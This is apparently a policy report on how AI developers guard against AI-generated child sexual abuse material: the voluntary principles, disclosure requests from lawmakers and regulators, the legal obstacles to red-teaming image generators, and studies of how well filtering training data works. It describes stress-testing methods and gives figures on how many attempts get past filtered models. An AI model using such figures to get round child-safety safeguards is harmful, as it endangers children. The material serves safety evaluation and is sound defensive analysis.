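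Metaphysic gave the clearest answer on the risk of mixing depictions of children with adult sexual content, saying that it separates the two before training. It reported that its detector for sexual content is around 95% accurate and that its age-estimation tools are less accurate. Removing all nudity, as Mistral tries to do, should also help. Google, Meta and OpenAI all offer image generation and signed a principle that includes addressing the risk, but none of them described a step to do so, though they may well take one. Thorn concluded that more companies need a strategy for this risk.

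#### Stress-testing

Every large developer that answered the survey said it tested its models for child-safety problems. Anthropic reported testing 100% of its models. Google gave the most detail. It said it had written more than 19,000 adversarial prompts (designed to make a model misbehave) and in 2024 had evaluated over 700,000 responses.

These figures measure effort. Google did not report what share of those 700,000 responses were abusive or whether that share fell after it changed the models, and no other company gave a failure rate. Meta described its testing as "highly effective" while noting that federal law limits what it may try. Both claims may be true, but nobody outside Meta can judge whether the testing is effective.

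Mistral's tests for its text and multimodal models were automated, and it named further red teaming as a priority for 2025. It had not yet gone back to assess older models that it still hosted. Metaphysic had run two practice exercises but had no regular programme. It said this was because it had put data curation first and its data governance did not require emergency red teaming.

#### Telling synthetic images from real ones

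Provenance is information about where a file came from and how it was made. The simplest way to record it is to attach it to the file as metadata. Civitai and Invoke said they do this for every image they generate, and Metaphysic said it had built provenance into all of its models using C2PA, an industry standard for recording it. Portnoff and Simpson still list the task as unfinished for all three companies, because anyone can strip metadata from a file and the companies had not addressed that problem.

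OpenAI also attached C2PA metadata to its images and used internal tools to help recognise its own output. It acknowledged that it was still working on the deliberate removal of these marks, but its answers come without a gap analysis, so no unfinished tasks are listed for it. Google requires its applications that generate audiovisual content to use a more robust method, such as its SynthID watermark, and Meta combined metadata with visible and invisible watermarks. According to Thorn, adoption of provenance methods among openly released models is "nearly zero". The gap matters most there because most of the abuse material comes from those models.

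#### Outside assessment and other gaps

Anthropic said it runs its own tests and also commissions tests from outside experts. Google buys intelligence reports on how offenders behave and uses them to write test prompts. Mistral had no comprehensive external red teaming, and OpenAI and Meta did not say whether outsiders took part in their tests. Thorn argues that outside testers find problems that internal teams miss, and it wants public-private partnerships that would let third parties test lawfully.

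The answers also show that a company's promise may not extend to its suppliers. Mistral offered image generation through Black Forest Labs, which had not signed the principles. Portnoff and Simpson note that Mistral had not confirmed what the supplier did to keep its models from producing CSAM. Mistral also had no protections against people using its coding tools to build nudify services. Thorn saw no meaningful safeguards of this kind anywhere in the industry. Coding models and AI agents have since become far more capable.

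The principle on publishing information about models is about telling outsiders what a company has done to prevent misuse. OpenAI's response did not address this. It said that it encourages responsibility through "close collaboration and communication with its product team". Anthropic said that it had added a child-safety section to its model cards. Mistral had not added one and was waiting for the final details of the EU's AI Act.

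### How much the progress report can support

Thorn states prominently that it did not audit or investigate any of the answers. An auditor would have asked Civitai about one small inconsistency. In October 2024, Civitai reported that it had blocked over 400 attempts to upload models optimised for producing CSAM. The annual report, which covers a longer period, gives the total since Civitai signed as 380. A running total can't fall, so either Civitai had changed what it was counting or one of the numbers is wrong.

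Thorn's summary of the year lists "real wins": hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts to generate harmful content, hundreds of abusive models removed, and millions of warning messages shown to users. In the annual report's figures, nearly all of this comes from Civitai, a model-sharing site. Civitai detected 338,292 abusive prompts, compared with 3,302 at Invoke, and only Civitai reported how many warning messages it showed. This is good news about one site but weak evidence about frontier developers, most of which gave no comparable figures. A count of blocked prompts also doesn't measure how many got through.

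Thorn is also in an awkward position as a monitor. It helped write the principles, relies on companies' goodwill to collect the answers, and supplies detection technology to some of them. OpenAI uses Thorn's classifier, and Mistral used its hash-matching service before dropping it. Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026) reports that 86 companies use the organisation's CSAM detection products. None of this suggests that Thorn softened its findings, and its comments on Civitai and Mistral are fairly blunt. But Thorn doesn't claim to be an auditor, and it would be a poor substitute for one.

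Thorn has not published a second annual report so far. Its page of progress reports listed nothing newer in May 2026, and its mid-year update in August did not mention one. On the same schedule as the first, a report covering April 2025 to April 2026 would have appeared by about October. None of the eleven signatories has therefore reported on anything after April 2025 through these reports. Individual companies still publish their own documents, such as Amazon's yearly transparency reports, but these don't address the nine principles one by one.

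Thorn had already loosened the arrangement by then. In 2024 it wrote that the companies "have also agreed" to publish their progress, but its later page describes annual reporting for all companies "who choose to participate". A company that now publishes nothing about its progress would be breaking its original promise, but it would not be subject to a reporting deadline.

### The White House commitments of 2024

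In September 2024, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse. The term covers CSAM and sexual images of adults made or shared without their consent. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to safeguard their training data and stress-test their models. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive of web pages many developers use for training, made only the promise about data.

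Much of this repeated, in places almost word for word, the Safety by Design principles that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had already agreed to. Adding Common Crawl was more valuable, because filtering its shared archive could help every developer that uses it. Adobe, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also agreed to remove nude images from training data when appropriate, depending on the purpose of the model. That could do more against concept fusion than removing CSAM alone, but the companies decide when removal is appropriate. Google and Meta did not join these commitments on training and testing.

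The companies made these promises to an administration that left office four months later. The administration had set no reporting schedule and named no one to check whether the companies kept them.

### From promises to standards

Thorn plans to turn the principles into technical standards that third parties could use to audit companies. In 2024 it started a working group at IEEE, the engineering body that wrote the Wi-Fi standards, to draft a recommended practice on child protection in generative AI. The group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to ballot. IEEE recommended practices are also voluntary, but a regulator or a large customer could require a company to follow one.

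In December 2025, Thorn and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a safety protocol called *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention*. It covers training, deployment, hosting and moderation. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* presents it as a set of practical steps for developers, model hosts and others. Thorn (2025) says the protocol builds on the Safety by Design principles and adds practices for newer threats.

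The protocol is advice from a government institute and a nonprofit. Thorn's announcement of it lists no company that has promised to follow it, so there is no commitment to check yet. In January 2026, a member of the UK Parliament asked whether the government would make the recommendations mandatory for all AI developers. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to the existing ban on CSAM, the duties in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Bill. These measures deal mainly with illegal material, the services that carry it and tools made to produce it, while much of the protocol concerns what a developer does earlier.

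The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* calls on Parliament to close that gap with an AI Bill that would make safety by design compulsory. It cites a poll in which more than four in five UK adults wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe by design. The question is easy to agree with, and the poll doesn't establish which tests Parliament should require. Still, the IWF sees the results of the voluntary approach every day, and its demand is a fair judgement of that approach.

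### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI released a child-safety blueprint, *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), on 8 April 2026. The company had taken feedback from NCMEC, Thorn and the Attorney General Alliance, which brings together state attorneys general, according to its *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026). The blueprint consists mostly of recommendations to others.

The first set of proposals is for legislators. OpenAI wants every US state to explicitly ban AI-generated and digitally altered CSAM, which 45 had done by August 2025. It also wants states to make clear that deliberately prompting a model for CSAM is a criminal attempt even if the model refuses. This would help settle the uncertainty over refused requests and strengthen the case for reporting the user. Third, it proposes a safe harbour that would legally protect companies that detect abuse, report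 it or do red teaming in good faith. OpenAI would itself benefit from this, but the proposal excludes negligent and reckless conduct, and the law does impede testing.

The second set concerns CyberTipline reports and is the most concrete. OpenAI recommends that a company include the file, the prompt, account details, the sequence of events and, where it can tell, whether the content is AI-generated. It also recommends combining reports about the same user or incident instead of sending one for every file, and including enough of the conversation in grooming cases for an investigator to understand what happened. US law leaves nearly all of this to the company's discretion, so reports would improve a great deal if the industry followed the advice.

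OpenAI's remaining recommendations are about safeguards. It says companies should detect and refuse abusive requests, notice when a user keeps rewording them, slow down or escalate suspicious accounts, and have people review serious cases. It also says companies should use "audited" AI systems to detect exploitation, but doesn't say who should audit them or whether anyone should see the results. It doesn't recommend that companies publish failure rates, detection rates or test results.

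OpenAI's blueprint sets no dates or targets for the company's own conduct and names nobody to check whether the company follows its own advice. Two state attorneys general, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah, welcomed the blueprint in its foreword but warned that the strength of a voluntary framework depends on how specific its commitments are and how willing the industry is to answer for them. By those standards, the blueprint is fairly specific about reporting but weak on accountability.

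OpenAI has since added to this with a new tool for detecting CSAM, guidance for developers and support for police investigators, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* on 16 November 2026. The company has released these, so they are easier to verify than a promise.

A few days earlier, OpenAI had signed a charter on safer AI for children at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual meeting on international cooperation, and pledged $2 million for research. The charter is mainly about children who use AI. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, the money will help researchers develop tools for measuring AI's risks and benefits for children. The research teams will control their own conclusions, and their findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive. OpenAI did not extend these terms to its own tests for CSAM.

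## What have developers been asked to disclose?

Developers have promised very little public information about how well their safeguards work, and officials and researchers have pressed them for more. Most official requests are about children who use chatbots. The most precise requests about offenders who misuse models come from researchers, who can't make a company answer.

| Date | From | To | Main concern | Must companies answer? |
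|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Australia's eSafety Commissioner | Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others | Offenders' misuse | Yes |
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general | 13 AI companies | Children using chatbots | No |
| September 2025 | US Federal Trade Commission | Seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | Children using chatbots | Yes |
| Around 1 October 2025 | Two Republican senators | Alphabet, Anthropic, Character.AI and OpenAI | Children using chatbots | No |
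| October 2025 | Australia's eSafety Commissioner | Four companion-chatbot companies | Children using chatbots | Yes |
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general | 13 AI companies | Chatbot users, including children | No |
| December 2025 | Four senators | Eight AI companies | Chatbot users, including children | No |
| January 2026 | Eight senators | Six platform companies | Offenders' misuse | No |

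A letter from senators or attorneys general is only a request. A few senators writing on their own cannot issue a subpoena, as a Senate committee can. Joint letters from attorneys general have no legal force either, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*, though each attorney general can sue a company under state consumer-protection law. The companies don't appear to have published a formal reply to any of these letters.

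### Letters from Congress

The most detailed letter about disclosure came from two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Chris Coons, and two Republicans, Katie Britt and James Lankford. In December 2025 they asked Anthropic, Character.AI, Google, Luka (which makes the companion chatbot Replika), Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to commit to "timely, consistent disclosures" when releasing models, according to *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), from Britt's office.

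The letter's text appears in Senator Brian Schatz's office's *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies*. In it, the senators call model cards and system cards the closest thing AI has to nutrition labels, and they describe several problems with them:

- Some companies launch a product before they publish its card.
- Companies follow no common standard, so the content varies.
- Each developer decides which releases count as major, sometimes without explaining why.
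- A company may leave a card unchanged after it learns something new about the model or changes the safeguards.

These problems matter for abuse imagery. Suppose a company publishes a card in March reporting that its image generator refused nearly every abusive test prompt. In May, offenders find a way around the refusals, and the company takes three weeks to fix it. If the company never updates the card, parents and regulators will still be reading the March result at the end of the year.

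The senators were not writing mainly about CSAM, though. Their examples are chatbots that engaged in suicidal fantasies with children, drafted suicide notes and gave instructions for self-harm. On misuse, they mention cybersecurity and biosecurity, and ask companies to keep the promises they made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit and in support of a G7 code of conduct. A company could keep those promises without publishing anything about CSAM.

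The senators asked for 11 commitments and set a deadline of 8 January 2026. They include researching the long-term psychological effects of chatbots, disclosing whether a company uses chatbot data for targeted advertising, and working with outside experts on safety evaluations, according to *Senators ask AI companies to commit to safety disclosures, citing teen suicides*, NBC News Clone's unofficial copy of an NBC News story. Of these, working with outside experts is the most relevant to misuse by offenders, because the experts could also test for such misuse.

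The companies said little at first. Microsoft declined to comment, Character.AI said it was reviewing the letter, and four others did not immediately respond. Anthropic and Meta referred NBC to their transparency websites, but that doesn't really answer the complaint that what companies publish is inconsistent and out of date.

The same four senators have since tried to turn the request into a legal duty. In September 2026, they introduced a bill under which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. A House bill from March 2026 would have the FTC set standards for what developers of "high-impact" models must tell the agency and the public. These disclosures would include a detailed summary of the training data, according to Representative Sara Jacobs's office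 (2026). The House bill isn't specific to child safety, and a developer could describe where its data came from without saying whether anyone had checked it for abuse images.

Two senior Republican senators had sent earlier letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Character.AI. They asked about age verification, content restrictions, human auditing and the reporting of safety incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Escalates Probe Into AI Companies Over Youth Safety* (2025). These letters also concern children as users. The letter to OpenAI, posted on the Senate HELP Committee's website, raises the cases of teenagers who took their own lives after using AI platforms.

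The letter of 13 January 2026 is different because it is about people who use AI to target others. Eight senators, all Democrats, wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Meta, X, TikTok, Snap and Reddit after users had altered photographs of clothed women to make them look nearly undressed. The letter is mostly about adults, but the senators also cite reports of sexualised AI images that appear to show underage girls, and of accounts selling illegal material. Senator Schiff's office (2026) published the full text, which has nine numbered requests. In short, the senators wanted:

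1. the company's definitions of deepfakes and non-consensual intimate imagery, and whether they cover suggestive images without nudity
2. its approach to enforcing its rules against such images
3. its content policies, including internal guidance for moderators
4. its policies on sexual or intimate content from chatbots and image generators
5. the technical measures it uses to prevent such images, such as filtering prompts or blocking edits
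6. how it finds deepfakes, and whether it uses hashes to stop people uploading them again
7. how it keeps users from making money from such images, and avoids doing so itself
8. its rules for suspending or banning users who post them
9. how it notifies victims

The companies had 16 days to answer. The senators also asked them to preserve related documents, including emails, chat logs and risk assessments.

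In all nine questions, the senators ask for a policy or a description. One request, for moderators' internal guidance, goes beyond what companies normally publish. But the senators do not ask how many such images a company's tools produced, how many requests its filters blocked, or how often the filters failed. Without those figures, they could receive full answers and still be unable to tell whether the company's safeguards work.

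It is also a little odd that the senators cite a WIRED report on Google's and OpenAI's chatbots but didn't write to OpenAI. They seem to have chosen companies that run platforms where the images spread, which leaves out some companies whose models can make them.

Senator Chuck Grassley has separately looked into the quality of the reports that companies send to NCMEC's CyberTipline.

### Letters from the attorneys general

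The attorneys general's letter of August 2025 is often listed with the others, but it was more a warning than a request for information. It followed a Reuters investigation of internal Meta documents. Meta had allowed its chatbots to flirt and act out romances with children as young as eight, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025). The signatories demanded guardrails against sexualising children and told the companies that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children. The letter, as published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), urges companies to "err on the side of child safety, always", but compliance with that instruction is impossible to measure.

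The December letter is much more specific. It went to the same 13 recipients, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and makers of companion chatbots such as Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI). The attorneys general asked for commitments by 16 January 2026 and meetings with the Pennsylvania and New Jersey offices, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). California, where most of these companies are based, did not sign.

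The letter deals with "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, roughly meaning that a chatbot flatters users or feeds their false beliefs. Its demands are set out in Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a law firm's summary. Several of them involve disclosure or outside scrutiny:

- safety tests on generative AI models
- independent audits that regulators can review
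- child-safety impact assessments
- access for outside evaluators before a model's release
- warnings that stay visible on the screen where users type

The attorneys general also asked for recall procedures with a proven record, staff training, and named executives responsible for these outputs. They wanted companies to run the tests before release and to notify users who had been exposed to harmful outputs, as PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) also reports. The letter mentions grooming, but as something a chatbot does in its own conversation with a child.

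An auditor who followed this letter would check whether a chatbot encourages a teenager's delusions, but not necessarily whether an adult could use the same company's image generator to make CSAM. Still, the 42 attorneys general could reuse most of their demands in a similar letter about offenders' misuse. Researchers also want testing before release and independent audits for CSAM, and the attorneys general have now endorsed both in principle.

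### Orders that companies must answer

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it question companies for a study without accusing them of breaking the law. It asked how they measure, test for and monitor harm to users before and after release, and what they do to reduce it, especially for children. It also asked how they make money from engagement and enforce their own rules.

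The FTC's questions about testing are close to what researchers want to know about misuse, but they concern the effects of companion chatbots on users. The answers also go to the FTC rather than the public. The agency can publish a study based on them but must protect trade secrets, so parents may never see a particular company's results.

In July 2024, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Discord, Snap, Skype and WhatsApp. The notices required the companies to report every six months for two years on how they tackle CSAM, grooming, livestreamed abuse and sexual extortion. They also covered AI-generated CSAM where it was relevant to the service. Companies that don't respond risk daily fines.

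The Commissioner publishes summaries of the answers, which makes these notices more useful to outsiders than the FTC's orders. But companies may not answer even when the law requires them to. When she published the first results in August 2025, she criticised Apple and YouTube for not saying how many user reports of child sexual abuse they had received, a basic figure that is much easier to produce than a classifier's recall.

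In October 2025 the Commissioner sent further notices to the companies behind four companion chatbots: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. These were about protecting children from sexual conversations and from encouragement to harm themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic received neither set of notices.

### What researchers want

Kale and colleagues make separate recommendations to researchers, AI companies and policymakers. Three of those for policymakers bear directly on disclosure.

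The first is that developers should have to disclose whether they filtered their training data for CSAM. Kale and colleagues cite the European Commission and eSafety as precedents. That requirement is about the least a developer could be asked to disclose, since a yes or no would satisfy it. Mistral, for example, could arguably answer yes based on its nudity filter alone. A more useful rule would require the developer to say which datasets it checked, whether it used hash matching, a classifier or both, and how many files it found and reported. None of this would require anyone to publish or share abusive material.

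Kale and colleagues want governments to require a child-safety risk assessment before a company deploys an AI system. The timing matters most for open-weight models, which a company can't recall once people have downloaded them.

The third recommendation is a legal route for vetted institutions to evaluate whether models can produce CSAM. It depends on legislators more than the other recommendations do, because US law lets only the police generate CSAM. A developer would therefore have trouble finding an outside team that could lawfully test its model directly. Meanwhile, Kale and colleagues ask developers to work with outside teams before release and to share what they know about how offenders behave on their platforms, so that any lawful tests resemble real misuse.

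They also want regulators to examine how model-hosting sites, search engines and app stores keep abusive models and apps from spreading. This would extend scrutiny to companies that don't train models. They suggest tracing AI-generated CSAM in circulation back to the models that produced it, a measurement no single company could make. If investigators kept finding images from one developer's model, that would be better evidence about its safeguards than anything in its model card.

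Kale and colleagues acknowledge that mandatory disclosure has weaknesses. Without clear standards for checking compliance, companies may publish statements too vague to be useful. Standards that are too narrow will soon be out of date, and regulators will enforce overly broad ones unevenly. They add that disclosure achieves little if a company can admit to having no CSAM safeguards and release the model anyway. That seems right to me, particularly for open-weight models, because a model card that discloses poor safeguards is unlikely to deter offenders.

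In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) ask the makers of tools meant to catch abusive material to publish model cards for those tools. Margaret Mitchell helped invent model cards in 2019, and they have since become normal for most kinds of AI, but François and colleagues say that child-safety tools have none.

The clearest example from François and colleagues is a company shopping for a classifier to find new CSAM. One type of classifier is trained on confirmed abuse images. Another combines a nudity detector with an age estimator, so its makers don't need to handle abuse images. The second type can miss an image in which the child's face is hidden or there is no explicit nudity. According to François and colleagues, a buyer typically can't find out which type a vendor is selling.

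They suggest that a card should include:

- error rates for AI-generated CSAM and for photographs separately
- error rates by the child's age, gender and skin tone, and by region
- any difference in performance between still images and video
- for grooming detectors, what conversations the model learned from and how it handles different languages

François and colleagues address this to the makers of detection tools. They count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM, with Thorn's and Google's accounting for most of the use that platforms disclose. It also matters to frontier developers, because Google is both a developer and a vendor, and OpenAI uses Thorn's classifier. A developer that buys a classifier without knowing its error rates can't tell the public how many abusive images the classifier is likely to miss.

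They propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC or the IWF keep a secure set of verified material to produce comparable figures. Vendors would submit their classifiers, and the body would run them and return the scores without showing vendors the images. This looks easier to arrange than the evaluations Kale and colleagues want, because the hotlines already hold the material they would need, and testing a detector doesn't require anyone to generate new CSAM.

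Two of the five authors, Camille François and Vinay Rao, work at ROOST, which builds open-source safety tools and could benefit if buyers started comparing products. Rao used to run the safeguards team at Anthropic, so he has also worked at a company that receives these requests. I don't think their interest weakens the argument much, since a buyer needs error rates whoever makes the tool.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI products for children, wants similar figures about chatbots. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), it asked platforms for regular, detailed data on how their safety systems perform. It said that it invites companies to disclose information for each of its assessments, but that they often provide nothing extra.

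### Five kinds of disclosure

These requests fall into five kinds. The table lists a request under a kind if it asks for any information of that kind, even just a description.

| Kind of disclosure | What it would tell outsiders | Requests about offenders' misuse | Requests about chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether and how the developer looked for CSAM, and what it found | Kale and colleagues | None of the main letters |
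| Test results | How often a model failed child-safety tests before release | Kale and colleagues | Attorneys general (December 2025), FTC, four senators |
| Safeguard performance | How much abuse the filters and classifiers catch or miss in use | François and colleagues, eSafety, eight senators | Common Sense Media, FTC, eSafety |
| Incidents and reports | What went wrong after release, and what the company reported and to whom | eSafety, Senator Grassley | Attorneys general (December 2025), two Republican senators |
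| Outside checks | Whether anyone independent has verified the company's account | Kale and colleagues, François and colleagues | Attorneys general (December 2025), four senators |

Test results and safeguard performance are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer tests an image generator before release with 10,000 adversarial prompts, using proxy concepts, and the model fails on 50 of them. After release, reviewers check a random sample of the images users generated and find that the output filter missed a third of the abusive ones. The first figure is a test result, and the second, which is much worse, measures safeguard performance. A company that published only the first figure would mislead readers, even though the figure was accurate.

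Incident figures are hard to interpret on their own. A company that reports 10,000 users to NCMEC may have a serious misuse problem, or it may look harder than a competitor that reports 50. Readers need to know roughly how the company searches and how much it misses, so companies need to publish figures on safeguard performance alongside the count.

Researchers have asked developers to disclose whether they checked their training data for CSAM, but officials have not asked this in any of the main letters. It is the simplest of the researchers' requests, because a developer could answer it without running new tests. Google has already disclosed that it found CSAM in its own training data.

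Outside checks for misuse are harder, so the demands about chatbots can't simply be extended to cover it. An auditor can lawfully pose as a distressed teenager and record what a chatbot says about self-harm, but trying to make an image generator produce CSAM may be a crime in the United States, even if the developer has invited the test.

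## Can a developer test whether a model will produce abuse material?

Developers normally test what an image generator will produce by writing prompts designed to get forbidden pictures and counting how often it produces them. When the forbidden content is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), each failure means the tester has created a new abuse image. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that US federal law doesn't protect companies or researchers who do this to make a model safer.

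The US ban has gaps, but they don't help testers much. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, notes that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated material, though not faked pornographic images of real teenage girls. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* describes a law that covers images of fictional children if they are legally obscene. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge under that law against a man for privately possessing AI-generated images, because the Constitution protects possessing obscene material in private. The judge allowed the charges of production and distribution to proceed. A tester who gets past a model's safeguards is producing the images, and can't know beforehand whether they will resemble a real child.

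Under the EU's AI Act, developers are now expected to have safeguards that "demonstrably" work. This is awkward for American companies, which have to show that their safeguards work without directly trying to defeat them.

### Four constraints

Kale and colleagues argue that ordinary AI safety methods don't fit child safety because of four constraints, including limits on data and evaluation. Developers face limits on holding CSAM, and privacy laws restrict their use of ordinary data about children. Evaluation is difficult because generating the material is illegal and nobody can publish a standard set of abuse images for testing filters.

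The third constraint is that offenders work together to get around safeguards, so a fixed list of test prompts soon goes out of date. Developers also have very little room for error, because a single output can be illegal and harm a particular child.

The last is staff welfare. Looking at abuse material can cause lasting trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder. Automated testing would spare people some of this exposure, but Kale and colleagues think human testers are still necessary because image generators are especially vulnerable to unusual prompts.

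Other dangerous subjects are easier to test. Leading AI companies legally write examples of malware and train models on them to recognise misuse. Researchers can get clearance to read classified government documents, but no equivalent clearance lets a developer's safety team generate CSAM. Legislators could loosen the constraints on data and evaluation, but offenders would still adapt and the images would still harm the people who had to look at them.

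### What developers do instead

The best evidence on companies' practice is a Stanford study published in July 2025, which found that legal risk was hindering red teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies (*New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). The researchers interviewed 52 people, but these included educators, police officers, legislators and victims, so the finding rests on only some of the interviews. The interviews took place between mid-2024 and early 2025 (Stanford HAI, *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*), and companies may have changed their practice since.

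Kale and colleagues report that some developers test proxy concepts and others avoid such testing entirely. Few companies discuss this testing publicly. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but didn't explain how. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, which specialises in this problem, said his organisation would do more red teaming if it were clearer which parts were legally risky. A small AI company with no child-safety lawyer has even more reason than Thorn to hold back.

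A developer that wants to stay within the law has roughly these options:

| Approach | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test the ingredients separately: ordinary pictures of children, and adult nudity | Whether the model has what it would need to make CSAM | Whether it would combine them, and whether safeguards would stop it |
| Test a harmless combination as a proxy | Whether the model can combine things it learned separately, and how often | Whether the rate would be similar for CSAM |
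| Test only the handling of text, with image generation switched off | How often the system refuses or blocks abusive requests | What the model would draw if a request got through |
| Don't test | Nothing | Any weakness, until an offender finds it |

Thorn suggests a simple rule that a model able to depict both children and nude adults can produce sexual images of children. The rule is a useful warning, but almost any general-purpose image generator can depict children, so the result depends mainly on whether the model can also depict nudity. A developer can't use the rule to determine which of two models that can do both is more dangerous, or whether changes to such a model made it safer.

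For a chatbot, text-only tests come closest to real misuse. US law defines CSAM as a visual depiction, so testing whether a chatbot will help with grooming does not generate CSAM. But Kale and colleagues consider developing sexual-extortion prompts for testing legally and ethically uncertain, and the staff who write them may need support too.

For an image generator, a text-only test measures the filter in front of the model. If a developer sends the filter 5,000 abusive requests and it blocks 4,950, the other 50 would have reached the image model, and the developer can't lawfully find out what it would have generated. Kale and colleagues suggest research into checks that stop before the image is complete, or that look for dangerous combinations inside the model. They say the second approach is unexplored as a way to audit models for CSAM, so developers can't rely on it yet.

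Even a good test's results are easy to misread. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) warns that a higher count of harmful outputs doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous system, since the company may have tested more. A rise from 20 failures one year to 60 the next could mean that the model got worse or that the testers got better at finding failures. A count of failures is of little use without the number of attempts and a description of how hard the testers tried.

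### Does cleaning the training data solve the problem?

Testing would matter less if developers could remove what a model needs to make CSAM. Removing abuse images from the training data is essential but not enough, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately, which is called concept fusion. Two sets of experiments suggest how much more a developer would have to remove.

#### Blonde hair and glasses

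Kale and colleagues trained small image models on photographs of celebrities' faces. In the main experiment, they used 4,000 pictures of blonde people without glasses and between 64 and 4,000 pictures of people with glasses who weren't blonde. They then measured how often the models generated blonde people with glasses, a combination that none of the training pictures showed.

With 750 pictures of people in glasses, the models produced the combination about 0.1% of the time. With 1,000, the rate was 1.5%. This jump is encouraging in one respect, because it suggests that a developer might prevent the combination without finding every picture. If 5,000 examples are dangerous and 500 are nearly harmless, an imperfect filter could be enough.

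But the threshold describes what the models tended to do by default, so it shouldn't be treated as a safety limit. When the researchers generated images in a different way, using black hair instead of blonde, the combination appeared about 9% of the time after only 64 examples of glasses. This result is more relevant because an offender is looking for what a model can do.

The experiment was also very simple, since the pictures were 128 pixels wide and glasses are a small addition to a face. Nobody knows whether the threshold would be higher or lower for a commercial model trained on billions of images, or for a combination as complex as CSAM.

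#### Filtering out children

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested a defence developers might use. They removed pictures of children from the training data and checked whether the resulting models could still depict a child in a new combination. They removed these pictures instead of sexual content partly because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit".

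The filtering was difficult. The researchers compared more than 20 automated ways of finding children, using pictures, captions or both. The best one found 94% of the pictures that contained a child, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures of people that contained no child. Its precision was 35%, so about two-thirds of the pictures it flagged showed no child.

They applied this filter to two datasets. The smaller had 2.3 million images, and they estimated that at least 9,800 pictures of children remained after filtering. The larger had 34 million images, all selected because they contained faces. The filter's recall was lower, at 87%, and about 519,000 pictures of children remained. A different method would have caught more, but labelling the dataset with it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and cost $23,400.

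Creţu and colleagues then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered datasets and asked them for images of a child wearing glasses. They chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. Human raters judged whether each image matched the request.

To measure the protection from filtering, the researchers calculated how many attempts a user would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. With the filtered model, a user would need 12 attempts on the smaller dataset and nine on the larger one, which means roughly 23% and 30% of individual attempts succeeded. Filtering lowered the success rate, but a user could easily make 12 attempts.

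The same formula helps interpret any published failure rate. If a model fails once in 1,000 attempts, a user who tries about 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that runs the model on its own servers has 3,000 chances to notice that user, although offenders can spread their attempts over several accounts. No one monitors the attempts when the model runs on a private computer.

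Filtering also made the children in the images look older. Raters judged their average age to be about seven for the unfiltered models and about 15 for the filtered ones. This may make a model less useful to some offenders, but the average apparent age is still that of a child.

Filtering also had side effects on harmless images. With the larger dataset, it made playgrounds harder to generate, probably because most of the playground pictures had children in them. When prompted for a mother, the filtered models generated older women. Better-targeted filters fixed some of these problems but created others.

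#### How complete would a filter have to be?

Kale and colleagues think partial cleaning may work, but Creţu and colleagues found that it offers little protection. The number of pictures left behind may explain some of this apparent disagreement. The smaller filtered dataset still had at least 9,800 pictures of children, about ten times the threshold in the glasses experiment. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and measured different things.

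If the threshold of about 1,000 examples held for a dataset of a billion images, 7% of which show children, a filter could miss no more than one in 70,000 of the images of children. The best filter in the study missed about one in 16.

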